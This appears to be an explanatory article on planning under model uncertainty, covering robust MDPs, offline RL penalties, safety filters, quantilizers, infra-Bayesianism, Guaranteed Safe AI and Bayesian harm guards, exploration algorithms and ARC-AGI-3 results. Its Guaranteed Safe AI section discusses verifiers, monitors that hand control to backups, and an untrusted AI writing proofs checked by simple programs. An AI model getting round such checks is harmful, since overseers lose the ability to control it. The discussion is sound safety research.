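The set of possible models can come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to construct a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. An exercise in a newer work with the same title (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if the true model is in the set, the plan's real value can't be lower than its minimum over the set. With a 95% set, the real value is therefore at least that minimum with at least 95% probability. Comparing more plans makes the optimizer's curse worse, but it doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the set limits the error for all plans at once.

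The guarantee covers the plan's average result, so a gamble that succeeds 98.5% of the time can pass the test and still lose 100 on the first try. Passing can also take a lot of data. An agent that has seen only successes needs 167 in a row before it can say with 95% confidence that p is above 98.2%. Even if p is really 99%, the chance of such a run is only 19%.

Iyengar's condition is *rectangularity*, which means that the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Suppose the mail robot's route crosses ten staircases, and it knows that the cleaners waxed exactly one of them. A waxed staircase causes a fall 1% of the time and a dry one never does, so the route's risk is 1%. A rectangular set allows all ten staircases to be waxed at once, which gives a worst-case risk of 9.6%. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) notes that researchers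 regard rectangular sets as conservative for this sort of reason. Dropping the condition makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément presents a proof that even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Standard robust planning can also miss the benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that ignores its history can guarantee a value of only 24.9, by choosing at random every time. An agent that remembers the result of its first try can guarantee 49.3. The robust Bellman equation above gives a value of 0, because it assumes an opponent that sees each action first and can make it the wrong one on every visit.

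### Pessimism about unfamiliar states

A robust planner needs a set of possible models for every state. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recordings and can't run new trials, so for many states it has no data from which to construct such a set. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a pessimistic model that assumes a bad outcome wherever the data are insufficient. It calls a state-action pair *known* if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is at most α. Any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

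Suppose the mail robot's rewards are at most R = 10 in size, γ is 0.99 and κ is also 10. HALT is then worth −1,000, so the robot won't enter a corridor it has no data on, however good the model's predictions about it are. Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in the pessimistic model is at most slightly higher than its real value. If the model gets the starting state right, the difference is at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², which is 19.8 for α = 0.0001. They also proved that the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

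(planner's own error) + 4γRα/(1 − γ)² + 2R/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. More data of the same kind shrinks the middle term but not the last one. If the best policy leaves the known region after 500 steps, the last term is 13. After 100 steps it is 732, and if the best policy starts with an unknown action, it is 2,000, the whole range of possible values. The robot may therefore stay safe and miss a much better route.

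The middle term contains the squared horizon of the older simulation lemma, so it is small only for a very accurate model.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a gradual penalty instead. Their planner maximises a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. If u bounds the total variation distance, λ is γ times the largest possible value. The reasoning is that if the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the agent can lose at most 1% of everything that comes later. Adding up the penalties along a policy's imagined path gives a lower bound on its real value.

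For the mail robot, the largest possible value is 1,000, so λ is 990. Suppose its model predicts no falls on the short route. The reduced reward for a quick trip is then 10 − 990u, which is more than the slow trip's 6 only if u is below 0.40%. This is stricter than the true limit on the fall risk, 0.66%, because MOPO's penalty is based on losing 1,000 in future rewards, and the robot has only about 600 to lose.

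Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, whereas MOReL ends the imagined run after one unknown action. On standard benchmarks, MOReL had the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and data set, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

Both guarantees depend on the agent knowing where its model is inaccurate. Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that u is never too low, but their program estimates it with a heuristic based on the networks' predicted variance. If every network predicts dry brakes but the floor is waxed, u can be close to zero, and the reduced reward is then no longer a lower bound.

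Penalties of this kind are still the usual remedy, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for robots and penalises only epistemic uncertainty. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops an imagined run when the run enters an unreliable region. This is equivalent to planning with a version of HALT worth 0 instead of a large negative number. An agent that normally earns positive rewards would avoid this HALT, but an agent that receives a negative reward at every step, such as the drone near the storm, would seek it.

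### Safety filters

A *safety filter* lets the planner choose the plan and intervenes only when an action could lead to a state with no safe way out. It is useful when designers trust their model of the dangers more than the planner's model of everything else.

To find the states with a way out, engineers use *reachability analysis*. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure in state s, such as the mail robot's distance from the edge of the stairs. Failure means a negative margin. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay safe:

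V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

The ordinary value of a policy adds up rewards, but this one takes a minimum, so later successes can't make up for a single fall.

When the robot drives towards the stairs at speed v, its best action is to brake. If it slows by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its safety value at distance d is d − v²/(2b). At 3 metres and 2 metres per second, this is 1 metre on a dry floor, where b = 1, and −1 metre on the waxed floor, where b = 0.5. The robot in the earlier example could therefore no longer avoid falling when it began to brake.

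A filter checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the safety value of the predicted next state is above a small threshold, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the safest action, here braking. A filter designed for b = 0.5 would have made the robot brake about 4 metres from the stairs, and the robot would have stopped in time on both floors. But this filter limits the robot to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre from the edge, while a filter that assumes a dry floor allows 1.4.

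This calculation needs an equation for braking, but many hazards, such as a tower of blocks that might topple, have no such equation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes the safety value inside a world model learned from camera images, using a classifier to recognise failures. In one experiment, the model's internal state has hundreds of dimensions, too many to compute the value exactly, so reinforcement learning approximates it.

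With a learned model, the filter can wrongly classify unsafe actions as safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a dangerous region. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place on the other side, so the filter would have let it through.

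Seo and colleagues therefore treat high uncertainty as a failure too. They train an ensemble to predict the model's next internal state and measure epistemic uncertainty u by how much more spread out the combined prediction is than the individual ones. The margin becomes

min { ℓ(s), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest uncertainty they accept and κ is a positive constant. Because this margin goes into the reachability calculation, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help ending up somewhere uncertain.

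The filter was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. The table gives results for 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
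| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third. The variant that didn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty had slightly fewer failures but often kept the arm from finishing its task, since it also avoided outcomes that were merely random.

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and put it on top. The tower fell in 90 of the 720 training recordings. The filter let a human operator tilt and pull blocks carefully but corrected erratic movements. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the new filter than with one that avoided only known failures. The replays show that the filter can interrupt a bad sequence, but they don't test a planner that responds to the interruption by looking for another way.

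Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar recordings. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses a dangerous unfamiliar one, because the calibration data contain no such transitions. They state that their method does not formally guarantee zero failures, and that it assumes a safe, familiar starting state and no unknown disturbances. A failure rate of 20% is far from the guarantee a robot can have when its model of the physics is exact, and even that guarantee holds only within the modeled physics.

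### Limiting the search

The methods described so far use a model to judge which plans are dangerous. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model to do this. The method starts from a *base policy* that people consider reasonably safe, such as the way human couriers choose routes. A *quantilizer* ranks the possible plans by predicted value and keeps the highest-ranked ones until together they make up a share q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to choose it.

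The bound takes two lines to derive. Let B(a) be the base policy's probability of choosing plan a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Restricting the choice to a share q of the probability multiplies each remaining plan's chance by 1/q, and the other plans have no chance at all. So Q(a) is at most B(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the expected cost is then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(a) c(a).

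This guarantee holds even if the cost function is unknown and the model is wrong in any way. If the couriers choose a disastrous route once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose one at most once in 100 times.

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 plans were unfamiliar and lost 2 each. Picking the plan with the highest estimate lost about 1.8 on average, and picking at random lost 0.02. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest estimates can lose at most 0.2 on average. It would lose about 0.05, because only two or three of the unfamiliar plans typically make it into the top 100.

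The same inequality limits how much the search can help. If only one courier in a million would think of a brilliant route, a quantilizer with q = 1% finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A smaller q gives the agent more freedom but weakens the bound. If the mail robot's base policy causes a fall once in 10,000 trips and the limit is 1 in 151, q can't be below about 1.5%.

Repeated choices are a more serious problem. If the robot quantilizes each of ten successive moves with q = 10%, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy, and the bound is useless if the harm depends on the whole sequence. Quantilizing complete plans instead keeps the factor at 10. But the robot must then follow its plan to the end, because replanning means choosing again, so it loses the protection replanning gives against small errors.

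The quantilizer also inherits the base policy's weaknesses in unfamiliar conditions. A courier's low accident rate on dry floors is weak evidence of safety on waxed ones. If the couriers' usual route becomes dangerous overnight, the bound still holds, but it is now a multiple of a much larger expected harm.

### When the truth is not in the set

Every guarantee above depends on an assumption made in advance. Robust planning assumes that the true transition probabilities lie within the set, MOReL and MOPO assume that the model has no large errors in familiar states, and the braking filter assumes that the floor is no slicker than b = 0.5. Quantilizers assume that the base policy has not become dangerous.

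A planner that judges actions by their worst case and rules out nothing has no reason to prefer any action. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the gamble's worst case is −100, which is worse than the sure 10. But if nothing is ruled out, the planner must also consider that taking the sure 10 could trigger a disaster, so every action has the same worst case. To be useful, the set of possibilities it considers must include the truth but be small enough to leave some plans acceptable.

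Each hypothesis an ordinary Bayesian agent considers gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe. The real world is more complicated than any agent inside it, so the true hypothesis is almost certainly not among them. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Appel and Kosoy introduced in a series of posts in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a convex set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis can constrain one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it could require the robot's brakes to slow it by at least 0.5 metres per second every second, but allow any pattern of people in the corridor.

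The agent finds the worst-case value under each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by each hypothesis's plausibility. Suppose it gives 90% weight to "p is between 98.5% and 99.5%" and 10% to "p is between 90% and 99%". The gamble's worst-case values are 10.32 and 0.8, and their weighted average is 9.37, so the agent takes the guaranteed 10.

Updating on new observations is harder than in the ordinary Bayesian case, because an agent that plans for the worst can end up undoing its own plan. An example from Grand-Clément's notes on robust planning, slightly simplified, illustrates this. A coin flip puts the agent in room 1 or room 2. In room 1 it earns 1 − p, where p is an unknown number between 0 and 1. In room 2 it can take 0 or accept a gamble worth 2p − 1. Before the flip, the best plan is to gamble half the time in room 2. The average is then

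½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼,

whatever p is, because a high p hurts in one room and helps in the other. But an agent that finds itself in room 2 and starts afresh sees a gamble whose worst case is −1, and refuses it. An agent that always refuses earns ½(1 − p) on average, which can be as low as 0.

Appel and Kosoy's update rule avoids this by recording, for each distribution in the set, what the agent would have earned in the situations that didn't occur. In room 2, the agent still counts the ½(1 − p) from room 1, so low values of p no longer look uniformly bad, and the agent sticks to the original plan.

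Later work turned these ideas into learning guarantees. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy consider an agent that has many such hypotheses, at least one of which is true, meaning that reality always stays within its set. Within that set, the environment may act as an adversary and react to the agent's past actions. They bound the agent's regret relative to the best value it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The agent doesn't need an exact description of the world, but at least one of its partial descriptions must be correct. Partial descriptions are much easier to get right, but they support weaker guarantees, since an agent can't guarantee that a robot will stop using a hypothesis that leaves out the brakes.

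### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build whole AI systems around explicit guarantees. Their framework has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can check.

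For the mail robot, the world model could state that the brakes slow the robot by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. The specification would forbid the robot to cross the edge of the stairs. At that braking rate, the robot needs at most v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² metres to stop, and the proof would show that the filter keeps v² below d, the distance to the edge. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a powerful but untrusted AI system could write the proof and a simple program could check it. But the proof would cover only the model. If water halved the brakes' strength again, to 0.25, the robot would fall even though the proof was still valid.

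*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where nobody knows which model is right. Its guard assigns probabilities to many theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. The guard updates these probabilities on the data and blocks actions that look too dangerous. But the data might by chance be misleading and lower the probability assigned to the true theory.

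They bound how far that can go. Under the true theory, consider the ratio

(probability of the data averaged over all theories) / (probability of the data under the true theory).

The ratio of the true theory's prior probability to its updated probability has an expected value of 1 however much data arrives. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's updated probability never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the updated probability never falls below 0.05%.

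This gives a bound on harm. The average prediction includes the true theory's prediction with at least that weight, and therefore

true probability of harm ≤ (average predicted probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

To keep the true risk below the mail robot's limit of 1 in 151, the average prediction would have to be below about 3 in a million. A less restrictive rule blocks an action if any single theory with a probability of at least 0.05% predicts a risk above the limit. At most 2,000 theories can have a probability that high.

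Such a guard could handle the wet brakes from the previous section. The theory that water weakens the brakes and the theory that it doesn't predict dry stops equally well, so 10,000 dry stops don't change their relative plausibility. The guard would therefore block a trip when it detects water near the stairs. But this works only if someone included the first theory among those the guard considers. The theory that the brakes fail on the 10,001st stop fits the old data just as well, and if the guard gives it enough weight, it will block the next trip for no good reason. The bound also requires the probabilities of a huge number of theories, which can feasibly only be approximated, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

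### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics of these proposals mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that the model is accurate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people worry about involve bodies, minds and machines that nobody can describe precisely enough for such proofs. For instance, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it affects human biology. Applying that model would also require accurate measurements of the actual situation. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon.

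Ammann (2025), who works on the approach, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model need not describe the whole world. It only has to be good enough for a particular task and specification, and it can give a cautious range where it can't predict exactly. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. AI systems could also help write the models, which people would then review.

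How convincing this is depends on the task. The mail robot's specification needs only one number about the floor, the lowest braking strength it allows, and engineers can test for it. These tests have the same statistical limits as tests of robotaxis, but engineers can at least measure the uncertainty. For an assistant that writes emails, a specification that nobody should be harmed through its advice depends on what readers do with that advice. A cautious model would allow for readers doing anything, but then the verifier would have to reject every email, and someone would have to justify any narrower assumption. Dickson's objection seems to hold here, and better theorem-proving wouldn't answer it.

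Proponents also plan for the model to be wrong. In Dalrymple's design, a monitor compares the system's observations with the verified model and hands control to a simpler backup when the two disagree. This works if the disagreement shows up while the backup can still act safely. On the waxed floor, the disagreement would have shown up too late, so the proof would also have to account for the distance needed for the handover.

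Both programmes have received substantial funding. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The agency chose to start with well-defined systems such as electricity grids, where operators already have detailed models. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and to use it as a safeguard on agents that do pursue goals. Neither programme has publicly demonstrated a guarantee for a general-purpose agent in an open environment.

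## How does exploring unknown dynamics differ from exploiting known ones?

A planner that avoids everything it can't predict never learns to predict it. Suppose an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 per step. The other is untried, with a 25% chance of giving 3 per step and a 75% chance of giving 0 per step. The untried action's average reward is 0.75 per step, so an agent that compares averages never tries it and gets a total of 10 over ten steps. An agent that tries it once can then keep whichever action is better. It gets 30 if the untried action gives 3 and 9 if it gives 0, for an average of 14.25 (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 9).

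*Exploration* is choosing an action to learn what it does, and *exploitation* is choosing one for the reward the agent already expects from it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses "exploitable" in an unrelated sense, to describe a model whose errors lead a planner to prefer a worse policy.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the increase in an agent's expected reward from being able to base later choices on what it has learned. In the example, the trial replaces a sure reward of 1 with an average of 0.75, an expected loss of 0.25. If the action turns out to be good, the agent gains an extra 2 on each of the nine remaining steps, which adds 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 on average. Subtracting the loss leaves 4.25, the difference between the expected totals of 14.25 and 10.

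An untried action is more worth trying when more steps remain. If n steps remain and p is the chance that the action is good, trying it is worthwhile when p is above 1/(2n + 1). This threshold is about 33% with one step left, 4.8% with ten, and 0.5% with 100.

Information that can't change a decision has no value in this sense. If the untried action could give a reward anywhere from −5 to 0.5, the agent knows even less about it than before, but no result would make it give up the certain reward of 1.

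### Plans that include learning

*Certainty-equivalent* planning replaces every unknown quantity with its best estimate and plans as if the estimate were exact. In the example, such a planner values the untried action at 0.75 and never chooses it. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner gets no new data and starts from the same estimate.

Keeping several models isn't enough either. The scheme from Gammelli and colleagues' textbook runs each candidate sequence of actions through several plausible models and averages the results. The sequence "try the new action, then take the sure one nine times" averages 0.75 + 9 = 9.75, and no other sequence that includes the new action does better. In the plan worth 14.25, the second step depends on the result of the first, so no fixed sequence can represent it.

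In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem as *dual control*. A control signal both steers a system and reveals how the system responds, and a good controller weighs the two effects together. For example, the mail robot could brake briefly 10 metres from the stairs. This would delay it slightly but show, while it can still stop, whether the floor is waxed.

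*Bayes-adaptive* planning solves the problem exactly, at least in principle, by making the agent's beliefs part of the state. If b stands for the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible dynamics, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over a of the average of [ r + γV(s′, b′) ],

where b′ is what Bayes' rule makes of b after the agent sees the result. Trying the new action moves b from 25% to either 100% or 0%. The planner foresees both possibilities and what it would do in each, so it needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

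Exact planning is out of reach for most realistic problems because there are too many possible beliefs. With two actions and two possible results for each, there are about a million different histories after ten steps and a trillion after 20, although many of them lead to the same beliefs. The agent's choices also depend on its starting beliefs. If it had begun with a 4% chance instead of 25%, it would have been below the 4.8% limit, so it would never have tried the action or found out that 4% was too low.

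### One estimate with two signs

Most practical methods use a simpler score:

predicted reward + α × uncertainty.

Suppose an agent scores each plan by adding α times its uncertainty to its predicted reward. Plan A has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, and plan B has a predicted reward of 4 and an uncertainty of 3. With α = 1, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so the agent tries the less familiar plan. With α = −2, A scores 3 and B scores −2, so the agent chooses the more familiar one. MOPO and MOReL penalize uncertainty, which corresponds to a negative α.

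Whether a planner should give uncertainty a positive or negative weight depends on the circumstances. A negative weight suits an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings, because it can't use unexpected outcomes to improve its model and uncertainty only exposes it to error. A positive weight can suit an agent that will face the same choice many times, because it can use what it learns from an unexpected outcome in every later choice, provided that the outcome doesn't destroy the agent. The same agent may need both weights for the same action, for example a positive one on an empty test floor and a negative one next to the stairs.

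An exploration bonus is only a rough substitute for the value of information. It would draw an agent to the action with a reward between −5 and 0.5, because the score doesn't account for whether the result could affect a later choice.

### R-max

R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is optimism in its purest form. It assumes that every action the agent hasn't tried often enough leads to paradise. The procedure is as follows:

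1. The agent marks every combination of state and action as unknown. In its model, each unknown combination leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward forever.
2. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it.
3. It records what each action really leads to. Once it has tried a combination m times, it marks the combination as known and replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies and rewards.
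4. It computes a new policy and continues.

MOReL does nearly the opposite by sending every unknown action to HALT.

Suppose the mail robot's long route is worth 600, as before, and there is an untried lift. With rewards of at most 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, R-max values the lift at close to 1,000, so the robot takes it. After m trips, the model reflects how the lift actually performs. If an average trip by lift is worth 8, the robot keeps using it. If it is worth 4, the robot goes back to the long route, having lost 2 per test trip.

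R-max's guarantee depends on its optimistic model, which doesn't underestimate the best policy's value by much. If the agent's policy mostly stays among known state-action combinations, the model's predictions are accurate there, so the agent earns close to the best possible value. Otherwise, the agent has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown combination, which can happen only m times for each one. With high probability, R-max is therefore nearly optimal on all but a limited number of steps, which grows as a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the effective horizon and the required accuracy.

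Random exploration has no such guarantee. Suppose there are 20 rooms in a row, each with one door that leads onwards and one that leads back to the start. An agent that picks doors at random needs about a million attempts to get through. R-max can set m to 1 in this case because each door always leads to the same place. It has 40 doors to try and reaches each within 20 steps, so it maps the whole building in at most 800 steps.

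When outcomes are random, m has to be much larger. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives 185 trials for estimating a probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the untried route were the stairs, with a 1% risk of a fall on each trial, the robot would have an 84% chance of falling at least once during those trials.

### E3

An earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh, E3, stands for "explicit explore or exploit". R-max never decides whether it is exploring, but E3 does. In a state it doesn't know well, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two plans from the same data:

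- an *exploitation* plan, for a model in which leaving the known states earns nothing from then on;
- an *exploration* plan, for a model in which the only reward is for reaching an unknown state.

E3 makes one plan with a model that treats the unknown as bad and another with a model that treats it as good. It follows the first plan if that plan is good enough, and otherwise follows the second.

Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the two plans is always useful. Suppose the mail robot looks 100 trips ahead and can earn at most 1,000. If its best plan within known territory earns 50 less than the best policy overall, the robot can only earn that extra 50 by going somewhere unknown. A visit there can add at most 1,000, so the best policy must leave known territory at least 5% of the time. The exploration plan therefore has at least about a 5% chance of reaching something new. Because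 the number of new things to reach is limited, E3 becomes nearly optimal after a polynomial number of steps, as R-max does.

The simplest version of E3 needs an estimate of the best policy's return to determine whether its exploitation plan is good enough. R-max doesn't need this estimate. But E3 switches explicitly between exploitation and exploration, which is useful in high-stakes systems because the operator can see when the agent is about to explore and could require it to get permission first.

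Both algorithms count visits to each state, which doesn't work for a robot that never sees exactly the same camera image twice. Newer methods estimate uncertainty with a learned model instead.

### Cautious in imagination, bold in reality

*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines both signs in one agent. It extends agents that train their policy on imagined trajectories, such as MBPO and DreamerV3. These agents choose actions both in the real environment and in imagination, and COPlanner changes how they choose in both.

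In COPlanner, the policy proposes a few actions (five in the version for MBPO). For each, the model predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and then followed its policy for several steps. Disagreement within an ensemble measures the uncertainty at each step. COPlanner adds up the predicted rewards and the uncertainties multiplied by a weight α, and takes the action with the highest total. With MBPO, α is +1 when the agent acts in the real environment and −2 when it uses the model to generate training data.

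The table shows the average improvement over each original agent on simulated control tasks, with eight runs per task.

| Original agent and tasks | Final performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO, eight DeepMind Control tasks | +16.9% | +40% |
| MBPO, four Gym tasks | +32.8% | almost doubled |
| DreamerV3, eight tasks with camera images | +9.6% | more than doubled |

Wang and colleagues also tested each half alone on four tasks and found that the combination worked best. The bonus for real exploration helped considerably on its own. The penalty in imagination helped less, and in one run on a task with rare rewards it kept the agent from learning a working policy, probably because it steered the agent away from the uncertain places where the reward was.

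On the tasks with camera images, COPlanner's prediction error was higher than DreamerV3's at first, because the agent was encountering more varied situations, but it later fell well below DreamerV3's. A rising error can therefore mean that exploration is working.

COPlanner penalizes uncertainty in rollouts of its learned model, where nothing can break, but rewards it in the environment itself, where something can. This makes sense when the environment is a simulator, since a fall wastes only a few seconds of training and the penalty is meant to keep wrong predictions out of the training data. The mail robot, however, would receive the bonus for uncertainty on the actual stairs. Because COPlanner weighs the bonus against predicted reward, it wouldn't seek out every possible way to fall, as an agent that explores for its own sake might. But it would still take a risk if the outcome were uncertain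 and the predicted reward were high.

### Surprise and information gain

Rewarding an agent for prediction errors encourages it to explore where its model is poor, but it also draws the agent to things that stay unpredictable however well it knows them. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, because a television showing random static would hold such an agent's attention forever.

*Information gain* measures how much an observation is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. It equals

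(uncertainty about the outcome) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true model).

The table compares the untried action from the opening example with a coin that the agent knows to be fair. For each, it gives the expected squared error of a yes-or-no prediction (whether the action yields 3, or whether the coin lands heads) and the information gain in bits.

| | Error, first trial | Error, later trials | Information gain, first trial | Information gain, later trials |
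|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried action | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks prediction errors always prefers the coin, while one that seeks information tries the new action once and ignores the coin.

The subtraction separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so disagreement among an ensemble of networks can approximate the result. Networks that have seen enough coin flips all predict a 50% chance of heads, so they stop disagreeing even though the flips remain random. COPlanner's uncertainty measure works this way, and Wang and colleagues describe it as close to the expected information gain. But where the networks share an error, they don't disagree, so the agent has no reason to explore there.

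Information gain also doesn't measure how useful the information is. The mail robot would gain 20 bits by learning which of 20 cupboards contain paper, with even odds for each, compared with 0.81 bits from the untried action. But only the untried action would improve its earnings.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has been a prominent public test of exploration since March 2026. It is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes benchmarks of general intelligence. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can use up to five keys, an undo action and clicks on a cell. It is not told the rules or what counts as winning.

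According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic notions such as objects, geometry and gravity. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

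The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline h for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If an even number of people did, h comes from the slower of the middle two. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

(h / a)²,

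with a cap a little above 100%. Thinking costs nothing. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 would score 1%, although in practice the official test stops an agent after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so the fifth level of a five-level game contributes a third of the game's score.

Under this formula, not knowing the rules lowers an agent's expected score. Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions, and an agent has a 20-action plan with a 50% chance of being based on the right rules. If the plan fails, the agent needs another 20 actions. An agent that tries the plan without testing the rules scores 100% half the time and 25% otherwise, or 62.5% on average. If three test actions would show which rules are right, an agent that takes them first needs 23 actions in total and scores 76%.

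The foundation's claim that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The table shows results on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
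|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a later change to the scoring rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

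In the spring, models often explored without drawing the right conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which scored below half a percent. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly saw what an action did but built a wrong theory of the game around it.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model turned games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Researchers have also pursued this approach deliberately, as in *Schema* (2026), which has agents discover unknown environments by inducing programs. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the use of explicit world models but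 called their robustness the key unknown. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though users complained of faults. On the provider's harness, that would be a gain of only 0.1 percentage points.

### What the harness changes

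ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The 37-point gap between the two scores therefore seems to come mainly from differences in memory.

More reasoning per move didn't close the gap between the two harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the provider's harness, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, partly because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

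Memory matters so much here because exploration helps only if the agent remembers the result. In the opening example, an agent that forgot the new action's reward would go back to the action with the certain reward, so the trial would lower its average to 9.75 without improving its later choices.

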